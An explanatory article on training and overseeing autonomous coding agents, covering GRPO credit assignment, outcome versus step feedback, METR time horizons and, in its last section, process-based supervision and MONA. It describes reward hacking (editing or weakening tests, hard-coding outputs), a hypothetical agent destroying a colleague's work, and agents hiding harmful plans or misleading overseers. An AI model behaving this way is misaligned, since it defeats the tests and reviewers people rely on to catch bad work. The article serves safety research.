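# Process-level supervision of autonomous coding agents

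## Coding agents and the two kinds of feedback

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository by itself, reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop until it stops and hands over a change. People who train or use such agents can judge them by the finished result alone, usually by running the project's tests, and this judgement is called an outcome signal. Process-level supervision uses process signals, which are judgements of individual actions or unfinished work.

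Step-level feedback has two possible benefits that are easy to confuse. It might help agents learn faster, because it locates their mistakes, and it might make them easier to oversee, because the supervisor sees more than the end product. Neither benefit guarantees the other. A scoring model can speed up training without helping human supervisors understand what the agent did, and a record that reviewers can easily follow may not help training.

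### Inside a session

The model works from a text that holds the task description and everything that has happened so far. It writes an action, such as a search for a function name. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, carries out the action and adds the output to the text. The model then reads the updated text and writes the next action. Each action and its result make up one turn. A session is all the turns an agent takes on one task (often called an "episode" in reinforcement learning), and a trajectory is the written record of a session.

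The same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks. Sessions also contain a lot of text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per session. A token is a word or a fragment of one, so a reviewer reading one such session would face about as much text as a novel.

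In a hypothetical bug repair, a program returns wrong results for some inputs, and the cause is in two of the repository's files. Four tests fail because of the bug, and 200 other tests pass. The agent works for 80 turns, which include searching, reading files that turn out to be irrelevant, making edits, and running code to see what happens.

A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and compares its output with the correct output. After turn 80, the harness runs all 204 tests. The four failing tests must now pass, which is evidence that the bug is gone, and the other 200 must still pass, which is evidence that the repair broke nothing else that they cover. If all 204 pass, the session gets a 1; otherwise it gets a 0. An agent that gets three of the four failing tests to pass therefore receives the same 0 as one that never opened the right files.

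This grader's main appeal is that it takes few resources to run and needs no human once the tests exist. But an agent that can edit the tests can make them pass without repairing anything, so well-designed graders restore their own copy of the tests before running them. Editing the tests is the crudest form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

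### From one verdict to 80 turns

Reinforcement learning turns such verdicts into changes in the agent's policy, meaning the probability that the agent gives to each action in each situation. A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set out for mathematics problems. The training program runs a group of sessions on the same task, gives each a reward $r_i$, and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

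$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ measures how much better or worse a session did than the group's average. Suppose eight sessions attempt the bug repair and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing session has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The training program then makes every token the agent wrote somewhat more likely if it came from a passing session and somewhat less likely if it came from a failing one. (The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy.) If all eight sessions pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

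All 80 turns of a passing session get the same advantage of +1.73, including both the edit that fixed the bug and a detour through an unrelated file. GRPO in this form does not attempt credit assignment, which means working out which turns caused the result. It relies on averaging over many sessions, where a useless detour appears in failures as well as passes, so the advantages it receives roughly cancel. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories. In long ones it loses information, because one bad command at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of sound actions after it.

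*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant of GRPO that gives a reward after each step of reasoning rather than only at the end. These rewards come from a process reward model, a model that scores steps or unfinished work. Another option is a rubric, a weighted list of observable criteria that a judge model uses to score a session. For the bug repair, one criterion might be that the agent reproduced the bug before it changed any code.

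### What to judge, when, and what for

Arguments about process supervision often go wrong because the term obscures three separate choices. An overseer chooses what to judge (the steps or the result), when to judge it (during the session or after it), and why (to train the agent or to supervise it in use). The bug repair illustrates nearly every combination of these choices.

| Example | Object of the judgement | Time | Purpose |
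|---|---|---|---|
| The harness runs the 204 tests after turn 80, and GRPO uses the verdict | Result | After | Training |
| A maintainer reads the finished change and declines to merge it | Result | After | Supervision in use |
| A process reward model scores all 80 turns once the session has ended | Steps | After | Training |
| An engineer reads the trajectory the next morning | Steps | After | Supervision in use |
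| A scoring model rates the half-done repair at turn 40, and the training program drops weak attempts | Unfinished work | During | Training |
| A monitor blocks a risky command at turn 30 before it runs | Steps | During | Supervision in use |

No row has a result judged during the session, because there is no result until the session ends. Running the 204 tests at turn 40 yields a process signal, even though the same tests later produce the outcome signal.

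People most often misclassify the review by an engineer who reads the trajectory the next morning. It is process-level because it goes turn by turn, but it is still late. Suppose the agent ran a command at turn 30 that wiped a colleague's unsaved work, then repaired the bug correctly. The tests show 204 passes. The engineer finds the destructive command, which the tests did not reveal, but the work is already gone, and only the monitor could have prevented the loss.

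Delayed feedback is much less of a problem in training. GRPO computes its update after the whole group of sessions has finished, so a score for turn 30 that arrives an hour later is as useful as one that arrives immediately. This is one reason evidence from training can't be assumed to apply to supervision in use.

The useful measure of feedback is signal density, which is how much trustworthy information about the quality of the work an overseer gets per turn. More judgements do not necessarily increase it, because a model can score each of the 80 turns and still provide very little signal if its scores are inaccurate. Getting trustworthy information is harder when the agent works faster than its supervisors can read, or knows more than they do. Methods meant to keep supervision reliable under those conditions are called scalable oversight.

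### From graded steps to outcomes alone

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of feedback comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people read a language model's solutions to competition-style problems and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a process reward model. They trained a second reward model only on outcomes, to predict whether a solution reached the right final answer.

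Each reward model rated many solutions to each test problem, and the final answer of the solution it rated highest was checked. The step-trained model's picks were right on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, and its lead over the outcome-trained model grew as the number of solutions per problem increased. On recent science and mathematics exams, which the underlying model could not have seen in training, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

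These two reward models had learned from different data, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the feedback type. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained model replaced the human labellers and every small reward model was trained on the same solutions. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Part of the gap arose because outcome training rewarded bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Outcome training improved noticeably when the large model, rather than a check of the final answer, decided which solutions were correct. Lightman and colleagues attributed the rest of the gap to credit assignment, since a step label shows where a solution went wrong. An earlier study by Uesato and others (2022), on easier problems, had found the two kinds of feedback about equal in final accuracy. Lightman and colleagues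 attributed the different result to scale, as that study had used far fewer step labels.

In the work that OpenAI publicly announced in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), one fixed model wrote all the solutions, and the feedback trained only the reward models that chose among them. The announcement described this as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which is easy to misread as saying that the researchers trained the problem-solver this way. The result is strong evidence that step labels make better graders, but it is only indirect evidence about learning speed and weaker still about oversight, although the researchers also made a safety case for judging steps.

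OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the finding would hold outside mathematics, and code gives a specific reason for doubt. One wrong line invalidates a proof, so it made sense to score a solution by the probability that every step was correct. But a coding session can include many wrong turns and still end well. People find bugs by opening files, ruling out the irrelevant ones and moving on, so a grader that penalized each wrong turn would discourage the exploration needed to find them.

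The field then turned to rewarding final answers. In Zhang's account, this shift began with models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward on mathematics problems and got long, capable chains of reasoning without any reward model. The approach was attractive because people had to label reasoning steps by hand, some 800,000 of them in OpenAI's experiment, while a program can easily check a final answer. Test suites can check code in a similar way, and researchers applied the method to coding agents, with tests in place of the answer key.

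The move to agents made the output being graded much longer. By Zhang's figures, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens of uninterrupted text on a set of hard competition problems. Agent sessions routinely run to between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens, and the agent receives feedback from its environment between turns. This has renewed interest in finer feedback. Zhang counts 56 new methods of credit assignment for language models between January 2024 and July 2026, and 31 of them deal wholly or partly with agents.

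### How long the tasks have become

The standard measure of task length comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on that update, the strongest models can now complete tasks that would take a person roughly a working week, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

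That week measures the task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, and an agent does not need to run that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from skilled professionals who start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would, so someone who already knew the code might need less time.

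METR obtains the number by fitting a curve. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the estimated chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. For many models the fall is gentle, and then the horizon at higher reliability is far shorter. Figures that METR (2026) published in a March note on its modelling assumptions put Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, at about 12 hours for 50% success and only a little over one hour for 80%.

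The exact horizons are less reliable than the trend. In that note, METR gave error margins that were often a factor of two in each direction, and its suite of about 230 tasks had few very long ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

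An agent's results on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can also be quite consistent. On tasks near the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If these had been training tasks, the agent would have learned only from the mixed third under GRPO.

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, but its staff still search the trajectories for reward hacking. Human reviewers read the suspicious trajectories and correct their scores before METR publishes a time horizon.

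## Theory: what one reward at the end can teach

GRPO learns nothing from a task on which every session gets the same verdict, and information theory gives a more general form of this limit. If an agent passes a task with probability $p$, the verdict on one session carries on average

$$b(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. The average peaks at one bit when half the sessions pass, and it falls towards zero as the result becomes predictable. At a pass rate of 5% it is about 0.29 bits. A pass is then a surprise worth 4.3 bits, but 19 sessions in 20 fail, and each failure is worth only 0.07 bits because it was the expected result.

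A longer session spreads the same verdict over more turns:

| Pass rate | Bits per session | Bits per turn, 50 turns | Bits per turn, 500 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.0057 | 0.00057 |

Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so the two effects often combine. Moving from 50-turn tasks that the agent passes half the time to 500-turn tasks that it passes 5% of the time cuts the information per turn by a factor of 35. GRPO doesn't use all of the remaining information. At a 5% pass rate, about two-thirds of groups of eight sessions contain only failures, and those groups leave the policy unchanged.

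These figures are upper bounds on the signal density of the verdict alone. The trajectory also contains error messages and test output, from which a reader could learn far more. GRPO uses this material only as context for the agent's actions, and the verdict alone determines whether an action becomes more or less likely. Step labels raise the upper bound, since one yes-or-no label per turn could provide up to 50 bits in a 50-turn session. They would provide much less if they were inaccurate or if each one were easy to predict from the one before.

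### Few bits, fast learning

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that moving from next-word prediction to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* are consistent with a very small flow of information. LoRA is a training method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, it could have absorbed at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on, with about 3 million adjustable numbers, learned as well as full retraining did.

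That result shows how little the model had to store. A small add-on would also suffice if the model needed only a slight adjustment, so the result does not show that the number of bits supplied determined how fast the model learned.

In practice, learning can be very fast. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, describes language models going from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand reinforcement learning updates, with strong gains sometimes after ten. It suggests that this happens because every bit of information in a verdict concerns success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. This explanation is supported by the essay's claim that methods like GRPO work better than training a model to imitate its own successful sessions, even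 though imitation gives the model a target at every token.

The essay still treats the shortage of bits as real, and uses it to explain why reinforcement learning works only on models that already succeed sometimes. A few well-aimed bits can strengthen skills a model has, but they can't teach it a language from scratch. Bits per turn therefore predict learning speed poorly for a capable pretrained model, but they matter more when the agent has a lot left to learn.

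The argument about well-aimed bits also applies only to the session as a whole. The final reward measures whether the session succeeded, but GRPO applies it to every turn, including turns that didn't affect the outcome.

### Critical and routine turns

*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) works out how much those irrelevant turns hurt learning. It calls a turn routine if every action the agent might take there leads to the same distribution of final rewards, and critical otherwise. In a debugging session, deciding which file to patch is probably critical. But once the agent has decided to look at the test failures, it hardly matters whether it runs the whole suite, runs one failing test or reads a saved log. The decision density $\rho$ is the average number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns.

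To see the effect of routine turns, let $u_t$ be the change in the model's parameters that would make the action at turn $t$ more likely. GRPO multiplies all these changes by one advantage $\hat A$ for the whole session. A turn-level method gives each turn its own advantage $\hat A_t$:

$$\hat g_{\text{session}}=\hat A\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t \qquad\qquad \hat g_{\text{turn}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat A_t\,u_t$$

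The turn-level advantage of an action is the expected reward after taking it minus the expected reward before choosing it. Computing it requires a value estimate, a prediction of the final reward from an unfinished session. A model trained to make this prediction is called a critic.

Suppose that at one routine turn the agent runs the whole test suite half the time and a single test the other half. Neither command affects the result, so the average advantage is the same number $c$ for both, and the expected update is

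$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\,u_t]=c\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)=c\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=0$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ and $\nabla$ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to one, so their sum cannot change. Routine turns thus contribute no signal on average.

In any single session, though, the update pushes the probability of the chosen command up or down. Each routine turn adds a random push, and the variance of the total grows in proportion to the number of routine turns. A turn-level method with perfect value estimates avoids this noise because it gives every routine turn an advantage of zero.

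Pernot and Retault measure the difference by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the average update divided by the standard deviation of the updates from individual samples. They hold the number of critical turns fixed and add routine ones. The signal stays roughly constant under both methods. GRPO's noise grows with the square root of the session's length, while the turn-level noise does not grow. It follows that

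$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{session}}}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

With five critical turns in a session of 50, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the right-hand side is about 3.2. With five in a session of 500, $\rho$ is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 10. The formula omits a constant factor, so it firmly predicts only that the advantage of turn-level credit roughly triples from the first case to the second. Averaging over $n$ independent sessions improves the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so, ignoring the constant, GRPO would need about 10 times as many sessions to match turn-level credit in the first case and 100 times as many in the second.

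### When the advantage shrinks

The proof assumes that the critical part of the task stays the same as routine turns accumulate. It also assumes that the agent keeps varying its choices on routine turns, that the sessions in a group don't all get the same verdict, and that routine turns don't affect the outcome at all. But an agent late in training may run the same command every time, so that those turns add little noise, and in a real repository even the choice between two test commands might matter slightly. If any of the last three assumptions fails, the real advantage is smaller, so Pernot and Retault present the inverse square root as an upper limit.

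Value estimates are the largest practical obstacle. If their errors are random and add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per turn to the update, the advantage becomes proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}$. Applied to the example, again without the constant, the formula gives:

| Noise from value estimates ($\sigma^2$) | 5 critical turns in 50 | 5 critical turns in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 |
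| 0.01 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.09 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The long session offers the largest potential gain but also loses the most to inaccurate estimates. Once the noise far exceeds the decision density, lengthening the session stops increasing the advantage.

The formula covers only errors that average out. A critic that consistently undervalues exploration would push the agent in the wrong direction, and more data would not correct this. The essay on information efficiency also argues that, for training methods in general, more computing power can average away noise but not bias. That may help explain why language-model developers have succeeded so well with GRPO, which is noisy but uses no critic that could be biased.

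### Tests of signal dilution

Pernot and Retault tested the prediction in a toy environment called Diluted Doors. The agent passes through four rooms, each with four doors, one of which is correct. Between rooms it makes up to 50 choices among paths that all lead to equivalent places. The reward, given only at the end, is the fraction of rooms in which the agent chose the correct door. As sessions lengthen from 4 turns to 204, the decision density falls from 1 to 1/51.

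The researchers could calculate exact values at the start of training. Turn-level credit had a signal-to-noise ratio 17.4 times that of session-level credit at the lowest density of critical turns, and 2.3 times when every turn was critical. Across the whole range of densities, the measured advantage followed a power law with exponent −0.508, very close to the predicted −0.5.

The gain in training was much smaller. At the lowest density, the agent needed about 225 updates to reach 90% of the maximum reward with session-level credit and 102 with turn-level credit. At a density of 1, the two methods needed about the same number. These counts also exclude the computation for the value estimates, which used eight fresh continuations from every state the agent visited. Scoring one 204-turn session took more than 1,600 continuations.

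The agent in this test was a network with 30,000 parameters. No one has measured the decision density of real coding sessions. The reward was also more forgiving than a test suite, because a wrong door took away a quarter of the reward and left the other rooms unaffected.

Evidence from language-model agents points the same way, with modest effects. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text-based household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Their method credits each turn with the change it makes in the estimated value:

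$$A_t=r_t+V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is any reward received at turn $t$, and $V(x_t)$ is the value estimate before that turn. The intermediate values cancel when the credits are summed, so the total always equals the session's advantage. Because this holds however inaccurate $V$ is, a correct total does not show that the method divided the credit correctly.

To improve the estimates, the researchers restored a few intermediate states and ran short continuations from each. This used 3.5 times as many environment interactions as the baseline method, though training took only 1.25 times as long. Removing the turn-level credit lowered success by 2.1 percentage points on the household tasks, 1.9 on shopping and 3.5 on the science tasks, which were the longest. That pattern fits signal dilution, but the three environments differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length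 or density.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Pernot and Retault compare two ways of computing an update, while Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask what a learner could achieve in principle from a fixed set of recorded sessions. They compared records that give a reward for every step with records that give only the total, and found that learning from totals is not fundamentally harder. It can require more sessions, but by a factor that is polynomial in the length $T$ (growing like a fixed power such as $T$ or $T^2$) rather than exponential.

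Their proof includes a method. The learner searches for a step-reward function whose sum over each recorded session best matches that session's total. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards in a second batch of records, and hands the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. If $J(\pi)$ is the true average total reward of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the average that the fitted function predicts, then with high probability

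$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded sessions, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant.

The important quantity is the coverage $C$, the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some situation more often than the recorded agent did. Suppose the recorded agent chose between two commands by a coin toss at each of 50 turns, the new policy always picks the first command, and the choices don't change the situations that follow. The new policy uses that command twice as often, so $C$ is 2. But the recorded agent would produce the new policy's entire session only once in $2^{50}$ attempts, or about once in $10^{15}$. Earlier analyses seemed to need coverage of whole sessions,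 so learning from totals looked hopeless for long tasks.

A fitted function might match every total even if it overrates turn 3 and underrates turn 40 by the same amount. Jia and colleagues show that such canceling errors do limited damage when many sessions pass through the same states. Sessions that reach the same state by different routes share the same range of continuations, so an error that varied with the route would make some totals wrong. An error that is the same on every route can cancel, but then it also cancels for the new policy.

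This argument applies poorly to coding agents, because a language model's state is normally the entire text so far, and two different histories never share a state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering individual steps then amounts to covering whole sessions. The two kinds of feedback remain comparable, but the guarantee is weak for both. Treating histories as equivalent when they leave the repository in the same condition might restore some overlap.

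The theorem also describes a learner that fits a step-reward function, which GRPO never does. Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed advantage of step feedback probably comes from the algorithms in use, not from a lack of information in the totals. Signal dilution is compatible with this conclusion because it is a weakness of one family of algorithms.

Their paper offers a way to turn outcomes into step rewards, too. A training program can return to an intermediate state, let some reference policy finish the task several times, and measure how much an action raised or lowered the average result. This is the action's advantage under the reference policy. If $\mu$ is the reference policy and $A^{\mu}$ its advantage, then for any other policy $\pi$

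$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at turn $t$. Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, the policy that collects the most advantage also earns the most true reward, even if the reference policy is a poor one. Potential-based rewards, which pay for changes in a measure of progress, rest on a similar cancellation. Rewarding each action by its expected final result does not have this property. It counts the same eventual success again at every turn, so it can favour a route that looks promising for a long time over the one that ends best.

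### The price of a single label

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated the polynomial factor that Jia and colleagues had left open. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's total reward, a learner with one label per session needs on the order of $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ sessions in the worst case, compared with $T^3/\varepsilon^2$ when it sees every step reward. Having only one label therefore multiplies the number of sessions needed by $T$, up to constants, which is a factor of 50 for 50-turn sessions and 500 for 500-turn sessions.

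Ren and Xie's worst case is a chain with two actions at each step, deterministic transitions and good coverage, so they attribute the extra factor purely to compressing many rewards into one number. That complicates Pernot and Retault's conclusion that decision density matters and length alone does not. In both their proof and their experiment, density fell only because routine turns made the sessions longer, so density and length always changed together. Even with no routine turns, a shared verdict mixes each turn's effect with the luck of all the others. The factor of 2.3 in Diluted Doors at a density of 1 is a small example.

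All these bounds assume that the total reward is a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie also studied tasks in which a session succeeds only if every step is right. For these tasks, the number of sessions needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With a combination lock of $T$ binary choices, for example, records of random attempts almost never include a success, and every failure looks the same however many choices were wrong. The learner may need on the order of $2^T$ sessions, or about a million for 20 steps. With a label on each step, it could learn the combination after a few attempts.

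A test suite that passes only when all 204 tests pass is somewhat like the lock. Real coding sessions are usually easier, because many turns are routine and agents can correct mistakes. If only five choices matter and each has two options, a random agent passes one session in 32, regardless of how many routine turns surround them. A pretrained agent should do better. The exponential result matters mainly for tasks with many critical choices and no partial credit, where a new agent almost never passes.

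The problem remains even when the learner collects its own sessions. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that learns efficiently from total rewards when a single distribution of experience could cover everything the candidate policies might do. But they also construct a two-step task with an awkwardly structured reward, where learning from totals takes a number of sessions that grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward function, while step rewards keep the number polynomial.

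Zhang likewise rejects any universal penalty that depends on length alone. The noise in an update also depends on the baseline used to compute the advantage, on how the pushes from different turns correlate, and on the kinds of session the agent produces. Earlier in the same survey, Zhang writes that the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly 100 times worse at 100 turns than at one, which fits poorly with this view. By the survey's formula, variance grows 100-fold, so the noise's standard deviation grows only tenfold.

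Most of the disagreement disappears when the claims are stated precisely. A single verdict can carry only a fixed maximum amount of information, so information per turn must fall as sessions lengthen. How much this slows learning depends on the algorithm, the share of critical turns and the way steps combine into a result. GRPO is especially vulnerable to this slowdown when there are only a few critical turns among hundreds of routine ones. A learner that models step rewards could avoid much of the slowdown if its data covered the relevant situations, but even the best learner can't avoid the extra factor of $T$ in the worst case.

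### Finding out what a turn contributed

Assigning credit to a turn requires knowing how the result would have differed if the agent had acted differently at that turn. Zhang sets out the conditions under which an experiment can estimate this. The researcher restores the exact situation before the turn, including files, running processes and any hidden state that could affect the result. From there, one branch takes the agent's actual action, and another takes an alternative drawn from a stated set of options. Both branches continue with the same policy, turn limit, grader and treatment of randomness. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's contribution, relative to those alternatives and under those conditions.

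The qualification matters because a turn's credit depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the bug repair, opening the right file at turn 12 contributes a lot if the agent would otherwise have given up, and almost nothing if it would have opened the file at turn 13 anyway.

Restoring the situation is also hard. Feeding the earlier text back into the model does not restore the repository, and a snapshot of the repository does not restore an outside server that has since changed. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results vary without any deliberate change.

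Logs can't replace this experiment without further assumptions. The choice of action must be unrelated to any unrecorded factor that affects the result, and the logs must include both actions in comparable situations. Zhang gives an abstract example in which these conditions fail so badly that it is impossible to tell from the logs even whether an action helped or hurt.

For example, each session might run on one of two equally common kinds of machine, chosen at random and not recorded in the log. Because of an unrecorded setting, the agent always uses command A on the first kind and command B on the second, and every session passes. If A works on both kinds and B only on the second, using A everywhere would pass every session, while using B everywhere would pass only half. If B works on both and A only on the first, the pass rates are reversed. The logs are identical in both cases, so collecting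 more of them would not show which command is better.

Scores from critics, process reward models and judge models have the same limitation. Zhang classes them as predictions or proxies unless someone has checked them against restored branches or a comparable test. They may still speed up training, since a prediction can be useful without identifying a cause. Decision density has to be estimated in a similar way. Pernot and Retault suggest running an agent forward from intermediate states to see which alternative actions change the results.

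Even exact turn-level credit reflects only the final reward, including any errors in how the tests measure success. In the bug repair, the command at turn 30 wiped a colleague's unsaved work but had no effect on whether the 204 tests passed. If the agent's other options at that turn would also have left the chance of passing unchanged, the turn counts as routine and the destructive command gets an advantage of zero.

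## Theory: when judging steps makes an agent safer

A person who read the destructive command at turn 30 before it ran could have given it a low score without knowing anything about the tests. The safety case for process supervision depends on judgements like that one.

### Ought's case and the doubts about it

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* made the case for process supervision in 2022. Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, called a system process-based if its task was divided into steps that people understood and supervised directly. In an outcome-based system, training optimizes the whole system for its final results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, and Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for similar reasons.

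Ought gave two arguments for judging steps. Some tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects decades ahead, have outcomes that no one can measure in time, so people can judge only the reasoning. Where a measure does exist, a capable enough system will eventually game it, because practical measures do not fully separate good results from results that only seem good.

The argument about missing outcomes applies only partly to coding agents, because tests can quickly show whether many repairs work, though not whether a design will still be easy to change in five years. The argument about gaming applies fully. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that hard-code the expected test outputs or copy a reference solution. It attributes this behaviour partly to rewards that depend only on the final state and don't constrain the steps before it.

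One commenter on Ought's post doubted that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. The commenter argued that if people know which outcome a system was optimized for, and in what environment, they may predict its failures better than they could for an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. People might then do better to spend their limited attention on specifying the outcome. Another commenter expected the operators of process-based systems to face strong pressure to optimize them end to end. Ought had conceded that the history of machine learning favoured outcome-based systems, and the later success of right-or-wrong rewards fits that pattern. The doubt about understanding is harder to settle. A reviewer can follow each of 80 turns in a coding session and still miss their combined effect.

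Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, questioned what counts as a process. Before an agent proposes a step, it does thinking that the overseer may be unable to follow. The proposal is the outcome of that thinking, so an agent trained to make good proposals is still pursuing an outcome. It could plan something harmful while composing a step that looks harmless. Process-based supervision does not ensure that the printed steps describe everything the agent is doing.

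After a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who had written in favour of process-based supervision, Byrnes described a version that does not depend on this hope. The agent can think for hours but cannot affect the outside world while it thinks. It then proposes a step, and an auditor judges a sample of these proposals before they are carried out. The resulting training update applies only to the thinking done since the previous step.

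Byrnes agreed that this solves one problem. Under ordinary training, an agent that gains extra access by chance and scores better because of it learns to seek more. Under the audited version, the benefits of that access never affect the training signal. The agent would still learn to make proposals look better than they are, which Byrnes considered much less dangerous. It might also acquire long-term goals by accident, since thinking about distant consequences helps it predict what an auditor will like. Such goals could stay hidden until the agent met a situation unlike any in training.

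### Forecasts of success and records of approval

Whether step scores provide this protection depends on where they come from. Many are estimates of eventual success, such as the value estimates behind turn-level credit and rewards computed by letting a reference policy finish the task from an intermediate state. SWE-MILE, a training method that measures a coding agent's progress by running its code, also derives its scores from outcomes.

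Scores that forecast success inherit every flaw of the outcome measure. If weakening a test makes a pass more likely, an accurate forecast will give a high score to the turn that weakens the test, and a more accurate forecast will do so more reliably.

An approval-based score records whether an overseer thinks a step is a good idea. The overseer can consider where the step is likely to lead, but scores it without waiting to see the result. A step that weakens a test therefore gets a low score unless the overseer sees a good reason for it.

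The name "process reward model" covers both models that judge steps and models that forecast outcomes. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on human judgements of whether each step was correct. A developer could instead train a similar model on how often sessions succeed from a given point, and its scores would be forecasts of success.

### MONA

Approval-based scores are not enough by themselves, because reinforcement learning normally maximizes the sum of all the rewards in a session. A step that the overseer dislikes can still become more likely if it leads to a large reward later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a method that stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. The overseer instead considers a step's future consequences when scoring it.

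In state $s_t$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r(s_t,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for one turn and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA favours the action that maximizes

$$r^{I}(s_t,a)+r^{A}(s_t,a)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The approval replaces the sum over later turns.

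To implement this, the training program splits each session into one-turn sessions and trains on each separately. In the bug repair, the result of the 204 tests would affect only the training on turn 80. For each of turns 1 to 79, the agent would learn from approval and any immediate reward for that turn.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are each necessary for the undeserved reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. The proof covers only what the training rewards, so the agent could still acquire the accidental goals that worried Byrnes.

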